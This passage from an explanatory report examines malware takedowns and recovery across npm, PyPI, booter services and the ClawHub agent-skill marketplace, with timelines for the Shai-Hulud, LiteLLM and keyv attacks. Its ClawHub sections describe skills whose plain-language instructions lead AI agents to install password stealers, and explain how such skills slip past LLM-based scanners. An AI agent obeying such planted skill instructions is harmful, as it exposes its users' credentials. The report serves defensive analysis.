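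At this speed, moderators can't keep up by removing versions one at a time. A moderator who spent one minute on each would need more than ten hours to remove what the attackers published in 22 minutes. It is more effective to remove the account or revoke the token the attackers use to publish.

Eight days earlier, the same worm family had spread without a stolen password. The attackers tricked the automated build system of TanStack, a widely used set of JavaScript libraries, into running their code. They took a publishing token from the build machine's memory and published 84 malicious files in six minutes. By the end of the day, the worm had spread to other maintainers, and Unit 42 had documented 373 malicious versions across 169 npm packages.

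On 12 May somebody made the worm's source code public. On 1 June an attack with closely related code hit at least 32 packages from Red Hat's cloud services, and Sonatype's *Mini Shai-Hulud npm Attack* (2026) reports 2,225 affected versions in a wave that began on 4 August. Unit 42 warns that these later attacks need not come from the same group, so, as with the hacked websites, the technique can come back without the original attacker.

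### Packages that their own authors withdraw

In the summer of 2026, some npm publishers began removing their packages themselves, before anyone else could. npm lets an author withdraw a package within 72 hours of publishing it. Xygeni's *Risky Business* (2026) follows one operator who published nine packages from seven accounts in fifteen days in August and withdrew eight of them. The average time a withdrawn package stayed up fell from 8.5 hours for the first four to 33 minutes for the last four, and the shortest time was 17 minutes.

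This operator's customers deliberately installed the packages to get a tool for cheating in supervised online exams, although the tool also included a script that extracts browser cookies. Xygeni found the same habit among unrelated publishers whose users were victims in the usual sense. One published four packages with names that suggested two-factor log-in tools and used them to steal saved passwords. The first stayed up for four and a half hours, and the other three for 36 to 38 minutes each.

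In these cases the attacker sets T, and can make it as short as needed while keeping R even shorter. On 28 August the exam operator published and withdrew three packages within 77 minutes, and no registry removed any of them. According to the published times, at least one package was available for 65 of those minutes, or 84%.

Xygeni, which sells automated scanning, suggests that such scanning has become faster and that attackers now withdraw their packages before a scan catches them. It calls this a hypothesis, because registry enforcement or simple experience could produce the same timing. But the exam operator's ninth package stayed on npm for at least two weeks and was still available when Xygeni wrote, so scanning had not forced that operator to hurry. The password thief's steady 36 to 38 minutes fits the idea better, since it looks like a deliberate setting.

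Whatever the motive, a cooldown is a good defense against these packages. Their authors withdrew fifteen of them, each within 13 hours and 23 minutes, so a 24-hour wait would have blocked all fifteen without having to detect them. It would not have stopped the ninth exam package, which stayed up.

### Recovery after police seizures

The most careful measurements of recovery concern DDoS-for-hire sites, or "booters", which charge a few dollars to flood a victim's internet connection with junk traffic. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those operating. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) tracked the effects in *Assessing the Aftermath*. Some of them had worked with the police on the operation and ran the warning page shown to visitors to the seized domains.

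Of the 48 booters, 25 came back under new domains, after a median of 19 hours and a mean of 66, and the other 23 never returned. On 5 May 2023 police seized another 13 domains, belonging to 11 booters, and all 11 came back, after a median of 42 hours. Nine of the 11 had already come back once, so the higher return rate does not show that seizures had become less effective. These operators were better prepared the second time. Some operators keep spare domains, and have done so since at least December 2018, when the FBI seized 15 booters. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) describes one booter that was busy again within three days on a domain registered six months earlier, where customers' old log-ins still worked.

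The two seizures were 142 days apart. By the formula, a booter that took 66 hours to return was reachable for 98% of that time. To cut that share to 50%, police would have had to seize every new domain within three days of its appearance.

The sites were reachable at new domains, but most customers did not return, and traffic was 80–90% lower than on the old domains. Vu and colleagues then used four separate counts to check whether there were fewer attacks.

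| Source of the count | Weekly attacks before December seizures | Weekly attacks after | Fall, allowing for trend and season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch, a network of decoy servers | 45,000 | 25,000 | 39% |
| AmpPot, a network of decoy servers | 80,000 | 40,000 | 43% |
| Netscout, alerts from customers' networks | 100,000 | 70,000 | 16% |
| Booters' own published totals | 55 million | 45 million | 13% |

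The Netscout row covers only UDP floods, the type of attack that booters typically sell. The last column comes from a regression that predicts the logarithm of each week's count from the long-term trend and the time of year, with an extra term for the seizures. For Hopscotch the seizure term is −0.499, and e^−0.499 is 0.61, so attacks ran at 61% of the expected level. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from a 3% fall to a 62% fall. Attacks often drop around Christmas anyway, so Vu and colleagues treat the measured effect as an upper limit.

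Attack numbers returned to normal about six weeks after the first round of seizures, and the second round, in May 2023, had no measurable effect. The two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both rounds, and new small services made up the rest. *Taking Down Booters*, a summary by the same researchers on Light Blue Touchpaper, suggests that a six-week reduction is still useful if police time takedowns for the school holidays, when attacks are most common.

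Criminal services that rent out malware or phishing tools have recovered in a similar way. In May 2025, police and companies seized about 2,300 domains used by Lumma Stealer, a password-stealing program that its developers rent to other criminals. Recorded Future (2025) reports that Lumma had infrastructure running again within days. Trend Micro's *Back to Business* (2025) reports that the number of accounts Lumma targeted among the security company's customers dipped only slightly in May and was back at its usual level by June and July. The developer wrote on a criminal forum that the authorities had wiped the server's disks twice but could not seize the machine because it was in a country outside their reach.

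Publishing the alleged identities of Lumma's core members in autumn 2025 seems to have hurt it more than seizing its domains did. Trend Micro (2025) then recorded a marked decline in Lumma's activity, and many customers moved to rival programs, though activity began to rise again in the week of 20 October. This is only one case, and because customers moved to rivals, total theft may have fallen much less than theft using Lumma.

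DanaBot, another malware service, was gone the longest. Police dismantled it in May 2025, and ThaiCERT's *DanaBot Resurfaces After Six-Month Hiatus Despite Major Takedown Operation* (2025) reports new activity that November, with rebuilt control servers on the anonymous Tor network.

The evidence conflicts on Tycoon 2FA, a phishing service that steals log-in sessions. Police and companies disrupted it in early March 2026. CrowdStrike's *Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown* (2026) reports that daily volume fell to 25% of its earlier level on 4 and 5 March and then recovered fully. Okta's *Tycoon 2FA phishing actors disperse, branch into new attacks* (2026) reports more detections in the weeks after the takedown, then a drop to 631 in April. Okta's numbers had been falling since July 2025, so the takedown may explain little of the April drop. The two companies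 protect different customers and count different events, but Okta also saw new servers appear within one to two days.

### What makes a return slower

Faster removal shortens T, the time an attack stays up, but an attacker can offset this by returning faster. Lengthening R, the time the attacker takes to return, requires taking away whatever the attacker reuses, which means fixing the security hole in a hacked website or revoking the credential for a stolen account.

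As long as a stolen token works, R is a matter of seconds, so revoking the token is the most effective single step against a worm such as Shai-Hulud. Secure.com's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* (2026) reports a mass reset of tokens after the wave of 19 May. But revocation can backfire. The version of 11 May installed a background program that tested the stolen GitHub token every 60 seconds for up to a day and erased the user's home folder if the token had stopped working. Sonatype therefore advises victims to remove the malware before they revoke anything, which gives the attacker more time. According to Unit 42, the program checked only the GitHub token. A registry could therefore have revoked the npm tokens at once without triggering the deletion, while victims cleaned their machines. Revocation also does little against attacks like the one on TanStack, which can get new tokens from a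 build system until the maintainers repair it.

Checking publishers' identities lengthens R for attackers who depend on new accounts. The exam operator's seven npm accounts all had unverified e-mail addresses, most of them from disposable-mail services, so each new identity cost almost nothing. Cost seems to matter, since in the rock-phish data the gang replaced free machines much more promptly than domains it had to pay for. Such checks would not have stopped the wave of 19 May, which came from a genuine maintainer's account. The packages from TanStack and Red Hat even had valid signed records of where they were built, because the attackers had used the real build systems.

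Strict checks at one company may also send attackers to another. Of the booter domains seized in December 2022, 88% had been registered in the United States, compared with 69% of those seized the following May. Lumma moved much of its hosting from the American company Cloudflare to providers that included Russian data centres. The number of booter domains is small, but both changes suggest a move towards companies that foreign police find harder to reach.

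Matching new uploads against removed ones forces an attacker to change the material as well as the name. It would have worked well against the exam operator, because the tool's files were byte-for-byte identical in the five packages Xygeni had copies of, despite the different names and accounts. Exact matching fails if even one byte changes, and the worm's main file differed in size between the waves of 11 May, 19 May and 1 June. A fingerprint from one wave would have missed the next, though it could still have caught the hundreds of copies within a wave. For a skill like clawdhub1, whose text contains nothing malicious, the marketplace would have to match the outside addresses its instructions link to.

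Matching a new upload to an earlier one requires a record of the earlier one, and researchers have little time to make that record when authors withdraw their packages within minutes. A registry receives every upload, so it could fingerprint each package on arrival and keep the fingerprint after the author withdraws the package. Xygeni proposes looking for new accounts that withdraw their only package within an hour, a simpler signal that doesn't require the package's contents.

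## How package registries find and remove malware

For most of their history, PyPI and npm let people install packages before checking them for malware. npm announced in July 2026 that it would scan packages before release, while PyPI still relies mainly on reports after release. A package goes through much the same steps at both registries, but different people carry them out.

| Step | PyPI | npm |
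|---|---|---|
| Upload | The publisher uses a token or an approved build system | The same, or a log-in with a second factor |
| Automated scan | Software flags look-alike names; outside researchers scan the code after release | GitHub's scanner checks the code |
| Availability | At once | After a hold of about five minutes |
| Report | Any logged-in user, or trusted reporters through a direct channel | Users and security companies |
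| Triage | An administrator | A GitHub reviewer |
| Quarantine | An administrator, or software acting on trusted reports | A hold for manual review, before release only |
| Deletion | An administrator deletes the release or the project | GitHub removes the version and makes an older one the default |
| Public advisory | An entry in the Python advisory database | An entry in GitHub's Advisory Database |

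### The people at each step

In 2023 PyPI had four administrators, most of them volunteers, who received malware reports by e-mail. According to PyPI's *Inbound Malware Volume Report*, one of them read each message, inspected the package and its publisher's history, usually removed the package, and replied to the sender. In 2024 PyPI added a web form for any logged-in user and a direct channel for trusted reporters. PyPI's *Safety & Security Engineer*, a review of that job's first year, counts 76 reporters, three of whom had each sent more than 200 reports, so a few outsiders do much of PyPI's detection.

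According to the same review, administrators resolved over 90% of issues within 24 hours, and more than 95% of those took less than a minute of their time. Nearly all of the delay was spent waiting for an administrator to see the report. PyPI had no round-the-clock team, and the longest wait in 2024, about 100 hours, fell over the 4 July holiday weekend.

GitHub runs npm with its own staff. In April 2026 GitHub wrote that npm publishes over 30,000 packages a day, that GitHub scans every version, and that hundreds of new packages a day contain malicious code. A reviewer confirmed each detection before GitHub acted, because a false-alarm rate of even 1% would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases daily. GitHub does not give the size of its review team. By GitHub's figures, npm receives as many malicious packages in about ten days as PyPI receives malware reports in a year. At Sonatype's lower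 count of about 46 a day, that would take six weeks.

The public advisory comes last and serves people who already have the package. It is a machine-readable record, which other tools can check, that a specific version is malicious. GitHub's Dependabot, which monitors a project's dependencies, can alert owners who use a listed package, but they must switch these alerts on (Honey, *How we took malware advisories beyond npm*). Some installers also check the records. The newsletter *this week in package management* (2026) reports that uv, a Python installer, gained an audit command in May that refuses pinned versions with a known-malware record.

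### PyPI's response times since 2023

PyPI (2025) says it processed more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025. It handled 66% of them within 4 hours and 92% within 24, and the slowest took four days. PyPI calls this significant progress, but its earlier figures don't clearly show any.

| Period | What PyPI timed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March to August 2023 | E-mail threads, first message to last | Most within about 8 hours |
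| Last two weeks of that data | 59 threads | 68% within 1 hour, 90% within 12 |
| September 2023, with a new shared inbox | 31 threads | 80% within 1 hour, all within 12 |
| August 2023 to August 2024 | All issues | Over 90% within 24 hours |
| 2025 | Over 2,000 malware reports | 66% within 4 hours, 92% within 24 |

In the 59 threads from 2023, administrators answered 75% within two hours, which is faster than 66% within four hours. But the samples are tiny and e-mail threads are not equivalent to malware reports, so the difference is not good evidence that PyPI has become slower. The safest conclusion is that PyPI has handled about nine in ten reports within a day since 2023.

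All of these figures count time from when a report arrives, so they measure handling time and leave out the detection delay. They also omit malware that nobody reports.

A chart in PyPI's 2024 review shows that the time from a malicious project's creation to its removal fell over the year from months and days to hours and minutes. The chart leaves out projects reported on weekends, when nobody may have been on duty, but this probably affects the time taken to handle reports more than the time taken to detect malware. If so, PyPI's improvement has come mainly from people finding malware sooner.

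### LiteLLM and Telnyx

In March 2026 attackers published malicious versions of two established Python packages, LiteLLM and telnyx. LiteLLM lets a program use many companies' AI models through one interface, and telnyx connects programs to a telephone and messaging service. PyPI's *Incident Report* traces both attacks to an exposed publishing token, which the attackers obtained through a compromise of Trivy, a widely used security scanner. The malicious versions stole passwords and keys from the machines that installed them.

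For LiteLLM, the first report came 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI quarantined the package 1 hour and 12 minutes later, a total of 2 hours and 32 minutes (the intervals are rounded). PyPI says the 13 reports it received through its "report as malware" button sped up its review. The response was fast compared with PyPI's yearly figures, and well inside the four-hour mark. Even so, people and programs downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times.

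The compromised LiteLLM releases were downloaded about 119,000 times during the attack, or about 780 times a minute. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 downloads a minute, so PyPI estimates that 40–50% of all installs were unpinned. The estimate assumes that traffic during the attack matched the weekly average and that every download was an ordinary install. Mirrors and security scanners also download packages, so fewer than 119,000 machines were compromised. If the downloads came at a steady rate, slightly more than half happened before the first report, so even an instant response would not have prevented them.

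Quarantine applies to the whole project, so while it lasts nobody can easily install the clean versions either. PyPI's staff then worked with the maintainers to replace the stolen tokens and delete the malicious releases.

Telnyx took longer, at 3 hours and 42 minutes in total. The first report came after 1 hour and 45 minutes, and PyPI quarantined the package 1 hour and 57 minutes later. Yet no administrator had to act, because PyPI automatically quarantines a project once the reports on it carry enough combined weight. Reports from trusted reporters carry extra weight.

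The automatic quarantine took 45 minutes longer than the manual one. PyPI has not explained why, but the rule suggests a reason. If one report does not carry enough weight, the quarantine has to wait for others, and a less popular package attracts fewer of them. Automation would then have replaced the wait for an administrator with a wait for more reporters. It should help most at night and on weekends, when the wait for an administrator is longest. Two cases are too few to show whether it is faster on average.

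npm had a similar attack at the end of the same month. Attackers published malicious versions of axios, a very popular JavaScript library for web requests, and they stayed up for about three hours. According to AgentScout's *Supply Chain Security Crisis* (2026), a secondary account, the attackers had spent weeks winning the maintainer's trust, and npm's own monitoring did not detect the result. GitHub's statement that it scanned every version for malware came within days of that attack. So a scan was already running, but it did not keep a poisoned version of a major package off the registry.

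### A scan before release

On 28 July 2026 GitHub announced that npm would scan packages before anyone could install them. GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* describes a delay of typically five minutes, or 15 or more at busy times or for large packages. After the scan, npm publishes the package, holds it for manual review, or blocks it. If npm blocks a package, its publisher may get a notice and a chance to appeal.

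Some legitimate packages, such as tools for testing a network's defences, look like malware to a scanner. Their maintainers must now declare them as "dual-use", add a file explaining their purpose, and publish them by a method that requires two-factor authentication, meaning a second proof of identity such as a hardware key. Maintainers can't remove the declaration in later versions.

OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* supports scanning packages before publication, since a malicious package does no harm if nobody can install it. But the article argues that npm is only running its existing scan earlier, and that this scan had already missed several waves of the Shai-Hulud worm. This is a reasonable inference, but GitHub has not said whether the scanner is the same. The article notes that GitHub has published no catch rate, false-alarm rate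 or deadline for appeals.

Another of the article's objections, that npm must now block packages automatically, is weaker. GitHub said in April that a person confirms each detection, and the article argues that no team could do this for hundreds of packages a day in five minutes. But the five minutes describe an ordinary release. A suspicious package can wait in the manual queue for as long as a reviewer needs, and the delay harms only its publisher. The main advantage of scanning before release is that delays in human review no longer expose users.

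The article predicted that five minutes would allow only quick checks of a package's files, which would catch copies of known attacks and miss new ones. A major attack tested this prediction a week later.

### The keyv attack

keyv is a small data-storage library for JavaScript with about 154 million downloads a week. On 4 August 2026 attackers used the GitHub account of its maintainer, Jared Wray, to add two malicious files and a line that runs them during installation. They also added a test that made the installation script look like an intended feature, and deleted it before the release. Datadog Security Labs' *'ChainDrop' worm compromises hundreds of popular npm packages* (2026) records that at 09:08 UTC a comment from Wray's own account warned against publishing anything until somebody had investigated the strange changes. It is unclear who wrote the comment, and it stopped nothing.

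The project's automated build system published the malicious keyv 6.0.0 at 09:35. The rest of the morning went as follows, in UTC.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:38 | The worm publishes its first infected package under another maintainer's name |
| About 09:39 | Elastic's monitoring raises an alert |
| 09:49–09:51 | Three people report the attack on keyv's GitHub page; the reports later disappear |
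| 10:09–10:14 | Nine more of Wray's packages come out with the same malicious files |
| 10:28 | The eleventh and last of Wray's packages, ecto, comes out |
| 10:39 | npm removes the first malicious version |
| About 11:15 | npm returns keyv to the clean version 5.6.0 |
| 11:19 | The public advisory on keyv appears |
| 13:18 | Last known malicious release |

The times come from Snyk's *Inside the keyv npm Compromise* (2026), Likhith's *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Elastic Security Labs, 2026), OSV's *MAL-2026-11524* (2026) and SafeDep's *keyv and cacheable npm compromise*. Most of these organisations sell security tools, but other researchers can check the release times against the registry.

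keyv 6.0.0 was thus up for about 1 hour and 40 minutes. Two of Wray's other packages, cacheable-request and flat-cache, were up for 28 and 31 minutes, and cache-manager for 56. Snyk found the other eight, including keyv, still in place as the default version at 11:16.

Safety's *The Worm That Signed Its Commits "Claude"* says that 5.6.0 remained keyv's default version throughout, so a plain install never fetched 6.0.0, which would mean fewer victims. Snyk's dated check of the registry contradicts this, and Likhith found that the attackers had rewritten the release script specifically to make 6.0.0 the default. Safety may have looked after npm had restored the old version. Either way, flat-cache may have reached more machines than keyv. Its malicious version was a minor update, which projects that accept any 6.1 release fetch automatically, while projects that ask for keyv 5 do not get keyv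 6.

### Did the scan apply?

GitHub did not give a start date for the scan in its announcement and does not appear to have explained how the eleven packages got through. *this week in package management* (2026) described the scan as running by 1 August, three days before the attack.

npm probably made at least one of the two packages, ecto and keyv, available without a five-minute hold. The GitHub release that triggered ecto's build appeared at 10:27:10, and npm's timestamp for the package is 10:28:01. If npm's timestamps show when a package becomes installable, ecto was not held for five minutes. If they show when the upload arrived, the attackers uploaded keyv at 09:35:00, and Elastic's monitoring had caught it by about 09:39. npm may have run a quick scan that found nothing, or no scan at all.

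If the scan did run, the attackers had left little for it to detect. Snyk compared keyv 6.0.0 with the previous test release and found that the library's own code was identical. The only differences were the two new files and the changes to the package's description that launch them. The larger file hides its text behind several layers of encoding, and the smaller one downloads Bun, a genuine program for running JavaScript, from its official GitHub page.

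StepSecurity, Likhith's employer, reports that its monitoring flagged the malicious releases within minutes of each publication, and Elastic's alert came just as fast, so a shortage of time does not explain why npm missed them. An automated check can quickly detect such a change, because the package had gained an installation script and two disguised files when it previously had neither. But a false alarm at an outside company takes up a few minutes of an analyst's time, while a false alarm at npm would block a legitimate release. npm therefore needs stronger evidence than Elastic does, and attackers benefit from the difference.

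npm had less excuse for missing the later releases. The worm used credentials stolen from infected machines to publish 2,201 more malicious versions of 433 packages, by Likhith's count. Raj (2026), in *NPM Malware Compromises keyv and cacheable with 500M+ Weekly Downloads*, verified fewer versions, 1,136 in all, but found an identical large file in every one. npm had a confirmed copy to match against by 10:39 at the latest, but releases continued for another two hours and 39 minutes.

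npm had done such matching before. After the first Shai-Hulud wave, GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) reported that it had removed over 500 packages and blocked uploads that matched the worm's known traces. Even OpenSourceMalware's sceptical article expected the new scan to catch exact reuse of a Shai-Hulud pattern. Either npm did not add this file to its scan promptly on 4 August, or the scan did not cover these uploads.

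npm removed the well-known packages first, or at least faster. At 18:10 UTC a Deliveroo package and a Picsart package still had malicious versions as their default, more than seven hours after the worm had reached those companies' packages. The person best placed to help could not do so. OpenSourceMalware's *New npm Worm Hits 400+ Packages Including Keyv, Cachable* reports that Wray had lost access to his account and could get no answer from GitHub or npm that day.

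### Why valid signatures did not help

PyPI and npm urge maintainers to stop storing long-lived publishing tokens, because a thief can use one weeks or months after stealing it. Under trusted publishing, the maintainer tells the registry which automated build may release the package, and that build receives a short-lived credential for each release. The build can also produce provenance, a signed record of the repository, the exact version of the source code and the build process behind the package.

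Provenance records are useful for detecting malicious releases by an attacker who has stolen only a token. In the axios attack, the attackers uploaded the malicious versions by hand, so those versions had no provenance record, which Likhith calls the clearest warning sign.

The keyv attackers controlled the maintainer's GitHub account, so they changed the source code there, and the project's own build then published the package. The signed provenance record correctly identified keyv's official repository and build as the package's origin, but it could not show whether Wray had approved the change. Any tool that accepted packages because they had valid provenance would have accepted keyv 6.0.0, much as it would have accepted the TanStack packages in May.

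Attackers can hijack a package's build without access to the maintainer's account. On 14 July attackers published five malicious versions of packages from AsyncAPI, a project for describing how programs exchange messages. Microsoft found that they had exploited an automated job that ran code from strangers' proposed changes with the project's own access rights. They then pushed code under the name of the project's bot, and the project's official build published the packages with valid provenance. Somebody had demonstrated the weakness on 29 April, and a fix proposed in May was still awaiting review at the time of the attack.

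Version 12 of npm's installer no longer runs installation scripts by default. This would have stopped keyv's malicious files from starting on machines using that version, but not AsyncAPI's malicious code, which had no installation script and ran when a program loaded the package.

Most of the worm's later releases on 4 August came from stolen tokens and had no provenance. Software could have rejected those releases wherever a package's earlier versions had provenance. Datadog found that the worm looked for npm tokens that skip two-factor authentication. After the May attacks, npm had cancelled every such token that could publish, according to *this week in package management* (2026), but builds that relied on them needed new ones, so by August there were tokens to steal again. In the week of the keyv attack, *this week in package management* (2026) reported that npm had restricted what these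 tokens could do.

### Staged publishing

Staged publishing holds a new package version in a queue, where nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. A build system or a stolen token can still add a version to the queue but can't release it. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* set out the plan, and npm introduced the feature in May 2026.

This would be a serious obstacle to a worm that publishes hundreds of versions in minutes, because each victim would have to approve the infected release in person. It would probably have stopped the first keyv release too. All eleven of Wray's packages came out through the build system, which suggests the attackers controlled his GitHub account, not his npm account. But OpenSourceMalware describes his npm account as the starting point, and if the attackers also had its second factor, they could have approved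 the release themselves.

PyPI recommends a similar check, in which the build waits for a person's approval on GitHub before it publishes. That would have been weaker protection here, because the attackers already controlled the GitHub account that would have approved it.

Approval only helps if the maintainer checks the release that is waiting. People who use coding agents approve nearly every prompt they see, and a maintainer who releases several times a week may fall into the same habit. But a request to approve a release the maintainer never started is much easier to notice than one more prompt in a long session. The larger limitation is that staged publishing is optional, according to GitHub. keyv's packages went straight to the public, so its maintainer had evidently not turned it on.

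### New packages and poisoned updates

Most malware on PyPI arrives as a new package, often with a name that resembles a popular one. The package starts with no users, so the attacker has to persuade someone to install it or wait for someone to mistype the name of another package. Taking several hours to remove it usually does little harm. PyPI handles nine in ten reports within a day, which works reasonably well against this kind of attack.

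A poisoned update of a popular package starts with all of that package's users, so attackers don't need to advertise it. LiteLLM's malicious versions were downloaded hundreds of times a minute. At that rate, a handling time of four hours would have meant about 190,000 downloads after the first report alone. A registry's average response time is a poor measure of how it handles such cases, because it gives LiteLLM the same weight as a single unnoticed fake, even though one compromise like LiteLLM can do far more harm than a thousand of those fakes.

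| Malicious release | Upload to first report or alert | First report or alert to removal or quarantine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, PyPI | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 12 min | 2 h 32 min |
| telnyx, PyPI | 1 h 45 min | 1 h 57 min | 3 h 42 min |
| axios, npm | Not known | Not known | About 3 h |
| keyv 6.0.0, npm | About 4 min | About 1 h 36 min | About 1 h 40 min |

More people and scanners watch popular packages, so detection can be very fast. For keyv, almost all of the delay came after Elastic's alert, although it's not clear when npm first heard of the attack. For the two Python packages, the delay was split about evenly. Faster reporting would have helped LiteLLM's users, whereas keyv's users needed a faster way for an outside company's alert to reach someone at npm who could act.

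Mistakes also do the most harm on popular packages. Quarantining a new and unknown package by mistake inconveniences its author, while quarantining keyv by mistake would break software builds around the world. However, GitHub's worry about a 1% false-alarm rate assumes that the same check applies to all 30,000 daily releases. A stricter check on only the few thousand most-used packages would produce far fewer false alarms and cover the releases where an hour's exposure does the most damage. GitHub already treats some publishers differently. Since June 2026, it has blocked high-impact npm accounts from publishing for 72 hours after they change their e-mail address or use a recovery code.

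A longer hold for such packages would need someone to examine them during the hold. Outside companies caught keyv within minutes, but only because it was already public. If npm gave trusted scanners access to packages during the hold, much as PyPI gives weight to its trusted reporters after publication, an alert like Elastic's could arrive before anyone installs the package.

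## How skill and tool marketplaces respond to malicious listings

Skills are mostly prose, so a skill marketplace has to judge what an agent will do after reading one, whereas a package registry mostly has to judge code. When attackers arrived on ClawHub in January 2026, nobody appeared to be checking uploads. The operators built most of ClawHub's defences over the following weeks, but malicious skills have kept getting past them.

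### How a skill or MCP server gets listed

A publisher can upload a skill to ClawHub or link it from a source repository. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes the checks as of May 2026. Three scanners examine the skill, then a program called ClawScan weighs their findings along with information about the publisher and uses a language model to classify the skill as clean, suspicious or malicious. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced 99.6% of the verdicts in the paper's data.

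ClawHub's scanners look for different things. VirusTotal, a Google service, runs the files through about seventy antivirus engines. A pattern matcher searches for dangerous commands and exposed passwords. NVIDIA's SkillSpector reads the instructions and rates how much damage an agent could do by following them. ClawHub also accepts only approved file types, which excludes compiled programs and archives, according to *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) by the security company Trail of Bits. skills.sh takes skills from code repositories that may contain any kind of file, and publishes scan results from the outside companies Gen, Socket and Snyk.

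The official MCP Registry stores only a description of each server. The program is hosted in a package registry such as npm or PyPI, or runs on the publisher's machines. Deleting a malicious server's entry keeps new users from finding it there, but the program stays available until its host takes it down.

It is unclear whether anyone can install a ClawHub skill before the scanners have finished. Koc and colleagues say the checks happen before a skill enters the catalogue. But OpenClaw told publishers in February that the VirusTotal scan runs in the background after publication, and *Beyond Maliciousness*, whose data come from July and August, found no mention in ClawHub's documentation of a mandatory review before publication. Even a gap of a few minutes would matter for agents that install skills by command.

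### Why instructions are harder to judge than code

An antivirus engine compares files with known malware, so it can miss a skill that directs an agent to do harm in plain language. OpenClaw warned of this when it announced the VirusTotal scans. For example, a skill might tell an agent to send a report to an outside address. That instruction is not malware, and whether it amounts to theft depends on whose address it is and whether the user knows about it.

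Koc and colleagues' data show that some warnings reveal little about intent. SkillSpector warned of data leaving the machine in 2.9% of the skills that ClawScan classified as clean and 3.9% of those it classified as suspicious. Many people want skills that have to move data, such as one that summarises e-mails and posts the summaries to a chat channel.

Legitimate skills can also look malicious. Anthropic's own skills for Office documents include a script that forces an extra compiled library into another program, and Trail of Bits found it hard to imagine a more suspicious thing for a skill to do. The script's stated reason is that some restricted environments block a feature the program needs. Because of this explanation, the language model in Cisco's skill scanner rated the problem minor. Attackers can write equally reassuring explanations, so a scanner that takes them into account will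 miss some attacks. Ignoring explanations would lead it to flag legitimate skills such as Anthropic's.

Knowing who wrote a skill is not enough to tell whether it is malicious. ClawScan marked a known OpenClaw maintainer's Roku remote-control skill as suspicious because it also accepted commands through Telegram without clearly disclosing this. MCP servers are similarly hard to judge because each tool has a written description that an agent may treat as an instruction.

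### The ClawHub campaign of early 2026

On 27 January 2026 the account aslaep123 published polymarket-traiding-bot, a supposed assistant for a betting site. Its instructions listed a required component that was actually a program for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) records 28 malicious skills by 29 January and several hundred more between 31 January and 2 February. One account, hightower6eu, published 354 skills, including 28 copies of an "auto-updater" under slightly different names.

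The malicious commands were poorly hidden. OpenSourceMalware's researchers found their first one within a few minutes of looking, and many were in plain text in a skill's opening paragraph.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw* dates OpenSourceMalware's report to 1 February, with updates on the next two days. According to *ClawHavoc*, an analysis by the Chinese security company Antiy, the security company Koi also found the campaign on 1 February and sent ClawHub a full list of the skills to remove. OpenSourceMalware contacted ClawHub's administrators and Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, several times by e-mail and social media before Steinberger answered a post. It took his reply to mean that the team would not remove the skills.

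ClawHub had begun to remove the malicious skills. VirusTotal (2026) described the account hightower6eu as highly active on 2 February, while OpenSourceMalware's report, last updated on 3 February, lists that account and two others as deleted. The bulk removal therefore probably happened on 2 or 3 February. OpenSourceMalware still found most of the skills in ClawHub's public GitHub repository, because deleting a listing did not delete the copy there.

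Deleting one account cleared most of the campaign, but smaller accounts lasted longer. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) found eight confirmed malicious skills still available on 5 February. Three belonged to aslaep123, and the oldest, polymarket-traiding-bot, had been up for nine days. OpenSourceMalware had publicly named all three at least two days earlier. The response therefore looks fast if one counts skills, but slower for the skills that required someone to act on a short list of names.

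The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* reported that users could now flag a skill. By 9 February, uploads were also sent to VirusTotal for scanning (Underhill, 2026, *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace*). This was 13 days after the campaign's first known upload, which was quick for a new host. In 2007 the Italian host alice.it took weeks to begin removing phishing sites.

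According to OpenClaw's announcement, ClawHub scans a skill by packing it into one file and computing the file's fingerprint. If VirusTotal already has a verdict for that fingerprint, it returns the verdict at once. Otherwise ClawHub uploads the file, and a Gemini language model summarises what the skill would do. ClawHub approves skills that the model classifies as harmless and blocks downloads of those it classifies as malicious. Suspicious ones stay available with a warning.

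ClawHub also re-scans every active skill daily to catch those that turn malicious after their first scan. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported a skills.sh campaign of this kind in August 2026. Because the scans are a day apart, a malicious skill can stay up for as much as a day after VirusTotal starts detecting it.

### What the counts of malicious skills counted

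Estimates of the campaign's size range from a few dozen to more than a thousand. They mostly disagree because the researchers counted different things.

| Count | Who counted | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| 76 | Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, early February | Skills confirmed by hand, out of 3,984 ever listed by 3 February |
| 314 | VirusTotal, 2 February | Skills from hightower6eu alone |
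| 341 | Koi, early February | Malicious skills among all 2,857 then listed, 335 of them from one campaign |
| 386 | OpenSourceMalware, 3 February | Skills from seven accounts |
| 824 | Koi, 16 February | Running total, after ClawHub had grown to over 10,700 skills |
| 1,184 | Antiy | Malicious skills that had ever appeared on ClawHub |

The figure of "over 1,100" that also circulates is probably Antiy's 1,184 rounded down. Antiy reports that ClawHub had 3,498 skills after the bulk removal. The 1,184 include skills that ClawHub had already removed, so dividing 1,184 by 3,498 does not show that a third of the marketplace was malicious.

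Koi (2026) best measures what a user faced on a given day because it checked the whole marketplace at one time. It found that about 12% of listed skills were malicious. OpenSourceMalware's count of 386 malicious skills is slightly too high because it includes both skills from the account danman60, one of which OpenSourceMalware itself marks as not malicious. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' count of 76 is too low because they did not have time to review every skill their scanners had flagged.

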